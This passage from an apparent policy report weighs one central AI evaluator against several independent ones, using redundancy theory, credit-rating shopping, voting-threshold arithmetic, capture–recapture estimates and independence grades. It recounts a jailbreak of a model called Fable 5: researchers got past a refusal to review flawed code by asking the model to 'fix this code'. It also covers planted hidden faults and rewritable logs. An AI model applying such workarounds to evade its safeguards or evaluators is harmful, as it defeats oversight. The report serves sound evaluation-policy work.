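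A single miss rate also obscures the faults that a central evaluator would miss even with a bigger budget, because they fall outside its remit. A benefits office that caught only half of the important omissions in its summaries would do far better than a central evaluator that never looked for them.

### Knowing the agency's work

The VA's chat tools show how much a central evaluator would have to learn about each agency. VA OIG found 135 prompts on an internal application where staff shared them, 79 of them clinical. In a sample of prompts, the most common clinical tasks were drafting notes and summarising patients' care. An evaluator that tested the same product as a general office assistant would have no particular reason to check whether it drops an allergy from a summary, and its staff might not know which omissions are dangerous. FEMA's officials, by contrast, knew enough about housing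 and disasters to expect their damage model to do worse in new regions.

An agency with this knowledge may not use it. The VA employs many doctors, but it didn't apply the testing and other safeguards for high-impact AI to its chat tools. It did apply them to Ambient AI Scribe, a clinical note-writing tool that does similar work. The department has since accepted the inspector general's recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

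A central body as small as CAISSI also couldn't test everything. The VA alone reported 90 high-impact uses of AI in operation. At two evaluations a month, testing them all would take almost four years, and many of the products would have changed by then. The actual time should be shorter, because testing a scrubber takes less work than testing an advanced model for weapons risks, and because several uses may run on the same model. But the VA is only one department, and CAISSI would still have its national-security work.

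Even people who want a stronger CAISSI don't expect it to do all this testing. Obernolte called its evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk. Kratsios thinks NIST should develop a common framework for evaluating AI systems and leave sector-specific measures to industry, MeriTalk's Weslan Hansen reports. Neither approach would make CAISSI responsible for knowing whether a summary of a patient's care leaves out something important.

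White House guidance for agencies that buy AI says that independent tests should use data that the vendor has no access to and that is as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. The obvious choice for the benefits office is letters from its own claimants.

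## How a system of several evaluators can fail

If the government pays for the benefits office to test models on its own letters and for CAISSI to test the same models for weapons risks, the usual justification is that overlapping checks catch more errors. They often do, but evaluators also change their behaviour when they know others are checking, and vendors can exploit having a choice of evaluator.

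### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with a pilot who landed an airliner with a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Landau explained that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted no two government offices to do the same job. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's objection that an organisation without overlap works only if all its units are perfectly reliable.

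Landau took the alternative from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Each added part makes failures rarer by a constant factor. If independent evaluators each miss 20% of faults, adding one raises the cost by about the same amount each time and cuts the share of faults that they all miss to a fifth of what it was.

Overlap also makes errors visible. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's claim that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors. It gives rocket launches as an example. The Defense Department was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and nobody knew that a launch could cost under $100 million until SpaceX built a rival rocket. A government with one evaluator has the same difficulty detecting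 errors in a clean report, because it has nothing to compare the report with.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, went further and attacked efficiency itself as a goal for public bodies. They described how Chrysler stopped keeping an inventory of parts, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They wanted independent experts to look for the failures that could ruin a whole programme, and managers to add redundancy only there. A government following that advice might pay two evaluators to look for backdoors but only one to check a chatbot that books meeting rooms.

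The arithmetic assumes that each part works as well alongside others as it does alone. That is reasonable for an aircraft's navigation units, but people may behave differently when they know someone else is checking.

### When more guards make a site less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. His reasons apply to most jobs where people check one another.

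One danger is that an extra part can bring down the whole system. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), which simulates Sagan's argument, explains this with aircraft engines. Each engine added to a plane lowers the chance that all of them stop, but raises the chance that one catches fire and destroys the plane. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. Among AI evaluators, it could be a careless office that lets thieves copy a model without safeguards.

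People may also do less when they believe that others will do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's numerical example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried assumptions in which each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

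| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points per added guard | Everyone loses 15% per added guard | Everyone loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The figures would be the same for evaluators that each catch 75% of faults when they work alone. A second evaluator helps in every column. Whether a fifth is useful or disastrous depends on how much the others relax. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on this for guards, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI evaluators either. He found the first column the least plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse at six guards. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a theoretical paper that builds on Sagan's, shows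 that adding checks can make a system less reliable through shirking alone, even if the extra checks cost nothing.

Having others alongside them can also make people braver. Bunn reports that guards at some nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stand and fight if the force were larger. Similarly, FedRAMP's reviewers might have insisted on a refusal if other evaluators had also been demanding Microsoft's encryption diagrams. But the review of GCC High also looks like a case of shirking, since each of the four organisations that examined it could leave the decision to another.

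Hiring in a hurry can also lower standards. Bunn cites evidence that, after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the attacks, some plants made guards work longer hours, lowered their hiring standards or held down pay. AI testing specialists are scarce, so 24 agencies that all had to set up red teams within a year would probably lower their standards too.

Sagan's remaining worry is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the extra checks make them seem safe. Suppose a benefits office has a clerk who compares summaries with the original letters and catches half of the faults that the evaluator missed. If the evaluator misses 20% of faults, 10% get past both the evaluator and the clerk. The government then adds a second evaluator, and because the two evaluators share some blind spots, 11% of faults get past both of them. If the office decides it no longer needs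 the clerk, claimants are slightly worse off than before, even though the government is paying for another evaluator.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, disloyal guards made the policy backfire, and shirking made the damage worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to a disloyal guard. The simulation's mechanisms came from Sagan's article rather than from data, so it shows that the argument is internally consistent but not how often these failures happen.

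### Ratings that issuers paid for

Unlike Sagan's guards, credit rating agencies competed for customers, which gave them a reason to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks were packaging home loans into securities, which were much easier to sell with a high rating. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the ratings market, and the issuer of a security chose which of them would rate it and paid the fee.

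*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that issuers shopped for the credit rating agency that would approve their securities, which pressured competing agencies to be lenient. The agencies also used similar statistical models, which underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide. When prices fell, many highly rated securities failed at the same time. It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the issuers' fees, because agencies using similar models would have made similar mistakes whoever paid them.

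Letting vendors shop around for a passing evaluation does damage even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each independently miss a fault 20% of the time, and a vendor with a faulty scrubber can try them one by one until it gets a pass. The chance that at least one passes the scrubber is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the vendor can hide the failures, agencies would be much safer with a single mandatory evaluator.

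Evaluators that miss different faults are useful when they pool their findings, but by the same arithmetic, their differences help a vendor that can choose which finding to show. If all five evaluators missed exactly the same faults, the vendor would gain nothing by shopping among them, and the miss rate would stay at 20%.

### Verifiers that developers would choose

Several US proposals would create a market in AI evaluation. Many of them build on an older idea, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out a full version of it. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical rules fast enough, and that the industry bodies that write technical standards aren't accountable to voters. In their model, the government chooses the outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators compete to find the best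 way of achieving it. The government licenses and audits these regulators, and companies must buy the services of one of them. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a regulator might oversee.

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to invest in better tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. They also expect some to work in many countries, with governments recognising tests done elsewhere. That would save money, but it could recreate the reliance on other countries' evaluations that led regulators to accept the 737 MAX's certificate.

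The nonprofit Fathom promotes a voluntary version. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set safety standards and license expert organisations to check AI systems against them. Companies that opted in would gain a trusted label and more legal certainty. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

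Congress and the states have taken up the idea in different forms. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. According to Weil, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. A verifier's certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed.

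Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under these schemes, as issuers did with credit ratings. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to grade leniently. A legal shield makes this worse, because the developer then gains more from the certificate than from being safe in ways the certificate doesn't cover.

Supporters of private verifiers answer that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that this would require a public body with enough expertise to challenge technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

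The reply is strongest for frontier models, because there are few of them. Suppose CAISSI retested one in ten of the products a verifier had certified and found 80% of the faults in them. If a lenient verifier had passed 20 faulty document scrubbers, CAISSI would have about an 81% chance of exposing at least one. If the verifier had passed only three faulty frontier models, the chance would be about 22%. To police a verifier of frontier models, CAISSI would have to retest most of its work. For ordinary office tools, checking a sample could cost far less than doing all the tests, provided CAISSI was willing to act on what it found.

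Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which manufacturers pay to certify their electrical products. Weil answers that a faulty appliance usually hurts the person who bought it, so buyers care about the UL mark. But an AI model may harm people who never chose to use it. UL also built its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down.

Weil would therefore make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers check the models, either themselves or through firms they hire. An insurer that evaluated a model too leniently would have to pay for the harm. Weil concedes that this incentive fails for the worst catastrophes, where losses would exceed what an insurer could pay, and wants public oversight to continue for those. Insurers could also share a blind spot. If they all hired the same evaluator, they would be like the simulated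 insurers that relied on one model of catastrophe risk and went bankrupt together.

### When agencies choose their evaluator

An agency that can choose among several government evaluators is also tempted to pick a lenient one, but less than a developer is, because the agency has to use the product. If software meant to remove names from Department of Labor records leaks some of them, the department has to deal with the complaints, so it has some reason to want a strict test.

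The official who picks the evaluator may still want the system to pass quickly. Where an agency puts adopting AI ahead of securing it, as inspectors found at the Department of Agriculture, staff would probably not choose the slowest and most demanding tester. Errors also don't always harm the agency. A faulty AI summary can hurt a benefits claimant without the benefits office ever hearing about it.

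If evaluators depended on fees that agencies paid for each test, an evaluator known for failing products could lose customers to another. A fixed budget would remove this incentive to be lenient, but it would also remove a reason to work quickly. Requiring every result to go to every agency would stop an official from discarding a bad one, and assigning evaluators instead of letting agencies choose them would prevent agencies from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

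### How many reports should block a system

Even if nobody can choose a lenient evaluator, a government with several evaluators has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose five evaluators test every system. Each misses 20% of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound systems, and their mistakes are independent. The outcome depends on how many evaluators must report a fault before agencies have to stop using the system.

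| Reports needed to block a system | Sound systems blocked | Faulty systems passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 (a majority) | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 | practically none | 67% |

Letting any one of the five evaluators block a system catches almost every faulty system but also blocks nearly a quarter of the sound ones. A majority rule blocks almost no sound systems and still passes far fewer faulty ones than a single evaluator would. Requiring all five to agree before blocking a system is as bad as letting the vendor shop for an evaluator that will pass it, because in both cases one evaluator's miss is enough to let a faulty system through.

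Suppose the five evaluators test 1,000 systems, of which 100 are faulty. If one report is enough to block a system, agencies lose about 204 sound systems, two-thirds of all those blocked. Staff who kept losing useful tools for no reason might start to ignore the evaluators. If two reports are required, agencies lose about 20 sound systems, and on average fewer than one faulty system gets through.

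The stricter rule, which requires one report instead of two, is therefore worthwhile in this example only if a missed fault does at least 290 times as much harm as a false alarm. A backdoor in a system that pays millions of people might meet that standard, but a tendency to write clumsy summaries would not. A majority rule is better than a two-report rule only if a missed fault does less than about four times as much harm as a false alarm.

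These comparisons change when evaluators tend to miss the same faults, as AI judges do. The next table uses the two models of correlated misses from the earlier comparison. In both models, each evaluator still misses 20% of faults, and any two evaluators both miss 11%.

| Reports needed | Faulty systems passed, if misses are independent | With a common cause | With faults of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
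| 1 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 (a majority) | 5.8% | 11.0% | 17.3% |

If evaluators miss the same faults only because of a single shared blind spot, such as all using typed test documents, a one-report rule, under which the government acts on any one evaluator's report, helps little. Faults in the blind spot get through under any rule, so the government gets many more false alarms and catches hardly any more faults.

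If some faults are harder to find than others, majority rule is a poor choice. Often only one or two of the five evaluators find a hard fault, and the majority overrules them. Five evaluators then do barely better than one. Kohli's AI judges fitted this second model better, which is a reason to be wary of majority votes among similar evaluators.

False alarms can be correlated too. If all five evaluators mistake the city of Jackson for a person's name, no voting rule will correct the error.

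Voting also makes little sense when someone can demonstrate a fault. If one evaluator produces a scrubbed page on which a handwritten name is still legible, four clean reports from evaluators that used typed pages are no reason to doubt the fault. It would be more sensible to start a closer check after any one report and use the result to decide whether to block the system. But this works only if someone can repeat the test and people agree on what counts as a fault. In June 2026 the American government acted on a report about an AI model when neither condition held.

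### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse such as hacking. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

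Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials the evening before the order to describe a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. If they were passing on Amazon's result rather than reporting their own tests, the calls amounted to one finding.

The US government in effect let one report block Fable 5, despite extensive earlier testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

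The security expert Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said that Amazon's researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted security flaws, which Fable 5 refused to review for security problems. The researchers then asked the model to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

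A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws. An official said that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That addresses how capable Mythos is, but leaves open whether Amazon's method had unlocked any of the capabilities that made it dangerous.

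Others had views, but none was an obvious choice to settle the dispute. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Moussouris was one of them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* complained that the country had "no neutral way to settle it".

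Anthropic later repeated the crucial test on its own and other companies' models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the one case where Fable 5 had produced code that exploited a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the jailbreak had not exposed any special ability. But it came from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, and a second evaluator with access to the Amazon report could have run the same comparison.

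According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable's original safeguards and a strengthened version, and its researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes talks between Anthropic's executives and Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wrote that the company had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. It is hard to tell how much the tests and the promises each contributed to the decision.

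The agreement also led to more false alarms. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. If the original finding was as minor as Anthropic maintained, users are being interrupted more often for very little extra safety.

A second evaluator could not have settled every dispute. The Decoder reported that some officials were angry at Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up a clearinghouse that could have approved it. Testing cannot determine whether the company should have waited. The industry also had not agreed on how to judge the severity of a jailbreak, so two evaluators might have reproduced Amazon's result and still disagreed about what the government should do.

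Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. An evaluator with no stake in Anthropic could check that score by running the same code through the other models.

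## Ways to combine a central evaluator with independent checks

A government can keep a central evaluator for most of the work and pay others for limited checks. Checking Amazon's finding about Fable 5, for example, would have been a small job for an outside evaluator. The table lists seven ways to combine the two.

| Arrangement | Blind spots it can reach | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A second evaluator with different methods | Fixed tests and graders | Another specialist team that needs access to models |
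| Outside red teams that take turns | Staff who look for familiar failures | Each new team has to learn the system |
| An internal team that argues against the verdict | Assumptions nobody has tested | Senior staff time, and managers may ignore the team |
| Short tests by each agency | Faults outside the central remit | Staff time in every agency |
| Tests exchanged with another country's institute | A narrow remit, unfamiliar languages, one chain of command | Neither side can easily share classified tests |
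| A common report format with separate tests | One test repeated everywhere | Scores are harder to compare |
| A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators | Vendors' influence over who tests them | A new public body, and fees to run it |

### A second team that works differently

The United States already uses two of these arrangements for its nuclear weapons. Each year the heads of the three weapons laboratories assess every type of weapon they are responsible for, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. The Energy Department may set up "dual validation teams" of experts from the other laboratories, and the statute on govinfo lets these teams do their own calculations and experiments. Each laboratory head must also have a red team, with experts from both other laboratories, to challenge the assessment and any dual validation.

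The compulsory check presumably costs less, because challenging an assessment takes less work than repeating it. A government could do the same for AI by having a small team challenge all of the central evaluator's verdicts and paying for a second evaluation only where a missed fault would do the most harm.

A second evaluation is worth much less if it uses the same methods as the first. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to test models on its behalf. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that Scale would run tests it had developed with the institute, and that developers of any size could use the service. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* relays the company's argument that the service would spare the government the cost of building its own testing infrastructure.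 This is a good way to test more models, but both organisations would miss any fault that the joint tests can't detect.

The government could tell the second evaluator which tests the first one ran, but not the results. The second team could then choose different documents, a different AI grader or a human grader, without knowing which verdict it was expected to confirm. A second check need not be expensive. The university team that exposed the excess emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars had a budget of about $69,000.

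Rotating outside red teams works on the same principle. Suppose the central evaluator misses a fault that persists through three releases of a scrubber, and each outside team has a 30% chance of finding it. If a different team tested each release and their misses were independent, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one team would find the fault. If the same team tested all three releases and missed the same faults each time, the chance would stay at 30%. Agencies would be using the faulty scrubber until a team found the fault, so rotation is a poor way to look for faults that do serious damage immediately.

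Rotation also gives more people access to models without safeguards. The teams could work on the central evaluator's premises so that no extra copies of the models leave the building. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for AI companies' secrets, in which only some auditors see them, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also proposes a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor.

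### Tests by agencies and by other countries

A benefits office can test a model on its own letters without a specialist red team, provided the fault is common enough. Suppose a model leaves out an important fact in one of every 100 letters it summarizes. By the formula used in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), the office must check 299 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. At five minutes a letter, that takes a clerk about 25 hours. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 letters, the same assurance would take about 2,500 hours, so local tests are good for finding everyday omissions but nearly useless for rare faults such as backdoors.

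Even weak local tests add up across 24 agencies, as long as an agency that notices a fault tells the others.

A foreign institute can help when a government blocks its own evaluator from publishing. An official who can stop CAISI from publishing cannot stop UK AISI, although the agreement under which the two share a model might restrict what either can publish. Foreign institutes also know languages and local risks that a central evaluator may not.

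Joint exercises have made only partial use of what each participating institute knows. Adan and colleagues report that in the 2025 exercise on AI agents, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had staff who could read the Kiswahili answers, but the lead institutes controlled the tools that scored them. The records can't show that this division of work caused the errors. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participating institute get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the testing and be free to publish.

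If two institutes exchange tests and each runs both sets, each will find more faults, but they will also tend to miss the same ones. To reduce this overlap, each could keep some of its tests private and share only the results.

### One report format and several tests

Evaluators can make their reports easier to compare without running the same test. Brundage and colleagues want every audit of a leading AI developer to follow a standard process and end in a report with standard headings, including scope, conclusions and reasoning. Auditors would still choose their own methods and could change the scope as problems emerged.

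The report would also give one of four "assurance levels", ranging from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a highest level where they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the first level and say that the top two are not yet feasible. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after an update, so that an agency would not have to work out whether an old verdict still applied.

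A standard format won't make scores from different tests comparable. To help with this, every evaluator could use a small set of common documents as well as a larger set of its own. If a scrubber scores four points lower on an evaluator's own documents than on the common ones, the evaluator's documents are probably harder. The common set would have its own blind spots, but it would be only a small part of each evaluation.

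### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

Verifiers have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws in September that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind both laws, points out that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they test.

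In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and choose the firm for each audit, instead of leaving that choice to developers. A fee that companies opt into would fund the system and help new auditing firms get started. They want the government to oversee private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to be neutral, expert testers themselves.

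Having the clearinghouse assign evaluators would stop vendors from shopping for a pass. In the earlier example with five evaluators, it would cut a faulty scrubber's chance of passing from 67% to 20%, provided the assigned evaluator's result was final. For the most dangerous systems, the clearinghouse could also assign a second auditor that uses different methods.

But accreditation might bring back the shared blind spot. If the minimum standards prescribe a particular test, every accredited firm will run it, and some may do little else. The clearinghouse would also be one more body officials could pressure, and if its fee were opt-in, a company that disliked its results might stop paying.

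Some related proposals rely on a nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could revoke a firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund. A nonprofit would run it, partly because competitors that pool money risk violating antitrust law. Both arrangements would keep day-to-day decisions further from the White House than a federal clearinghouse would.

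### The aluminium tubes

An internal team that argues against the verdict is useful only if its argument can change something. American intelligence agencies formally disagreed in this way before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the official inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, describes what happened.

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy.

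The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which set out the agencies' joint view, recorded both departments' dissent. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that a one-page summary for President Bush did too. The CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed but kept to its own view. When officials first discussed the tubes in public, in September 2002, they spoke as if nobody disagreed, according to ISIS (2003), a research institute that studies nuclear weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges and concluded that the rocket programme best explained them.

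Most agencies had sided with the CIA, but their agreement was weak evidence. The army's experts on conventional weapons had said that the tubes would make poor rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets, which matched the tubes exactly. Two other agencies that backed the CIA specialised in intercepted communications and in imagery.

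A simple check could have exposed the mistake. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA refused in early September 2002 on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The Energy Department also weakened its own objection by still agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing other evidence that the commission found flimsy. Its analyst later told the commission that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war, but denied any political pressure. Only the State Department dissented from the overall conclusion.

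Requiring an AI evaluator only to record objections is therefore too weak. A better rule would let its internal critics demand a test before the verdict goes out. If they suspect that a scrubber fails on handwriting, someone would have to run handwritten pages through it. Agencies should also receive the objection with the verdict, so that officials can't easily present a disputed finding as settled.

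This is a single case, famous because the dissenters were right about the tubes. Critics who are wrong also use up testing time, so an evaluator might limit how many tests critics can demand.

### Planting known faults

Before paying for a second evaluator, a government can test whether that evaluator would catch faults the first one misses. A third party plants known faults in some copies of a system, leaves other copies sound, and gives them all to both evaluators without saying which have faults. Anthropic's auditing game used a similar setup with a single hidden objective.

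Suppose two evaluators each miss ten of 50 planted faults, and seven of those misses are the same. If their misses were independent, they would share only about two. The second evaluator catches three of the first one's ten misses, or 30%, but with so few misses the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With 200 faults and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 17% to 47%, so a serious comparison needs hundreds of planted faults.

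The sound copies matter too, because they reveal false alarms. Kaur illustrates this with two hypothetical red-team methods that both report a fault in 90% of faulty systems. The first also reports a fault in 10% of sound systems, and the second in 85%. A clean result from the first method reduces the odds that a system is faulty to a ninth of what they were, while one from the second reduces them only to two thirds, because the second method rarely gives a clean result, even for sound systems.

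Planted faults can reveal only the blind spots that the person planting them has thought of. If that person and both evaluators overlook handwriting, the evaluators may still get excellent scores. Faults that agencies discovered only after a system was in use make a more realistic test. The government can give each evaluator an old version of the system that still has those faults and see whether the evaluator finds them.

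### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and then catching a second batch. The more of the second batch that carry tags, the smaller the population probably is. People have also used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of faults in software, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

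A government could use it by having a second evaluator retest a sample of the systems that the central evaluator has finished. Suppose the central evaluator finds 12 faults in the sample, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second evaluator has found half of the first one's faults. If it finds half of all faults, its ten findings imply that there are 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

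The two have found 16 different faults between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples and gives a margin of error. Here, that version gives a total of about 19, and the upper end of the 95% range is about 25, so there could be anywhere from zero to nine unseen faults.

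More seriously, the formula assumes that the evaluators' misses are independent. If they are positively correlated, the estimate is too low. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 scrubber faults are easy and each evaluator misses 5% of those, while 20 are hard and each misses 80% of them. Each evaluator finds 80 faults, and both find the same 73. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 73, or about 88. The two have already found 87, so only one fault seems to be left, but there are 13. The evaluators overlap so much because both find most of the easy faults, but under the formula a large overlap implies that they have found nearly everything.

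Faults that neither evaluator can find don't affect the estimate. If the sample with the estimated 20 faults also contained ten that involve handwriting, and both evaluators used only typed pages, neither evaluator's list would change, but the number of unseen faults would be 14 instead of four.

Even a mild correlation between searches can make the share of items they miss look much smaller than it is. In an example from *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), the second of three searches has a 60% chance of finding an item that the first one found and a 50% chance of finding one that the first missed. Together, the three searches find 87.5% of the items. An estimate that treats the first two as independent gives 95.4%, which implies that the three searches missed 4.6% of the items instead of 12.5%.

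Two lists alone can't show whether this is happening. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains that testing for independence takes at least three sources. A third evaluator may catch few additional faults, but it would let the government check whether the first two tend to find the same ones. Faults that none of the three could find would still go undetected.

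The estimate can also be too high if the second evaluator deliberately looks where the first one didn't, because their lists will then overlap very little. A government using capture–recapture should therefore let both teams search the whole system without direction, at least for the sample. The teams will probably tend to miss the same flaws, in which case the estimate is best read as a minimum.

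### Grading independence

Until a government has such measurements, it can at least record how independent each evaluator is. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three grades, each from 0 to 3:

- **Who controls the evaluator.** A team that reviews its own work gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. An outside firm that the audited organisation pays gets 2. An evaluator that a third party appoints and pays, with an enforceable right of access, gets 3.
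- **What tools it shares with the system it tests.** An evaluator that uses the same family of AI model and the same software gets 0. One that shares no AI components gets 3. If nobody will disclose which tools are involved, the grade can't exceed 1.
- **Who could alter its evidence.** The system's own account of what it did gets 0, and ordinary logs that the provider could rewrite get 1. Signed logs that an outsider has witnessed get 2, and records from protected computing environments that stop even the provider from inventing them get 3.

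The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. FedRAMP's reviewers, for example, did not work for Microsoft, but they depended on it for their evidence about how GCC High encrypted data. A regulator-appointed evaluator gets 0 if it relies on the tested system's own AI model, however good its evidence is.

Official guidance tends to consider only who controls the evaluator. A British risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a team could follow this advice and still get an overall grade of 0, if its testers used the same AI model as the system and its operators could rewrite the logs.

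The single grade can hide important differences. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the internal team with different AI tools and protected records gets an overall grade of 1 and reports about half of the missed faults in its worst category. A regulator-appointed evaluator with equally different tools but only the provider's logs also gets 1, but reports none of the faults that require tamper-proof records. This is a good reason to publish all three grades along with the lowest.

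None of the grades measures whether the evaluator ran the right test. An evaluator could score 3 on control, tools and evidence after testing a document scrubber only on typed pages.
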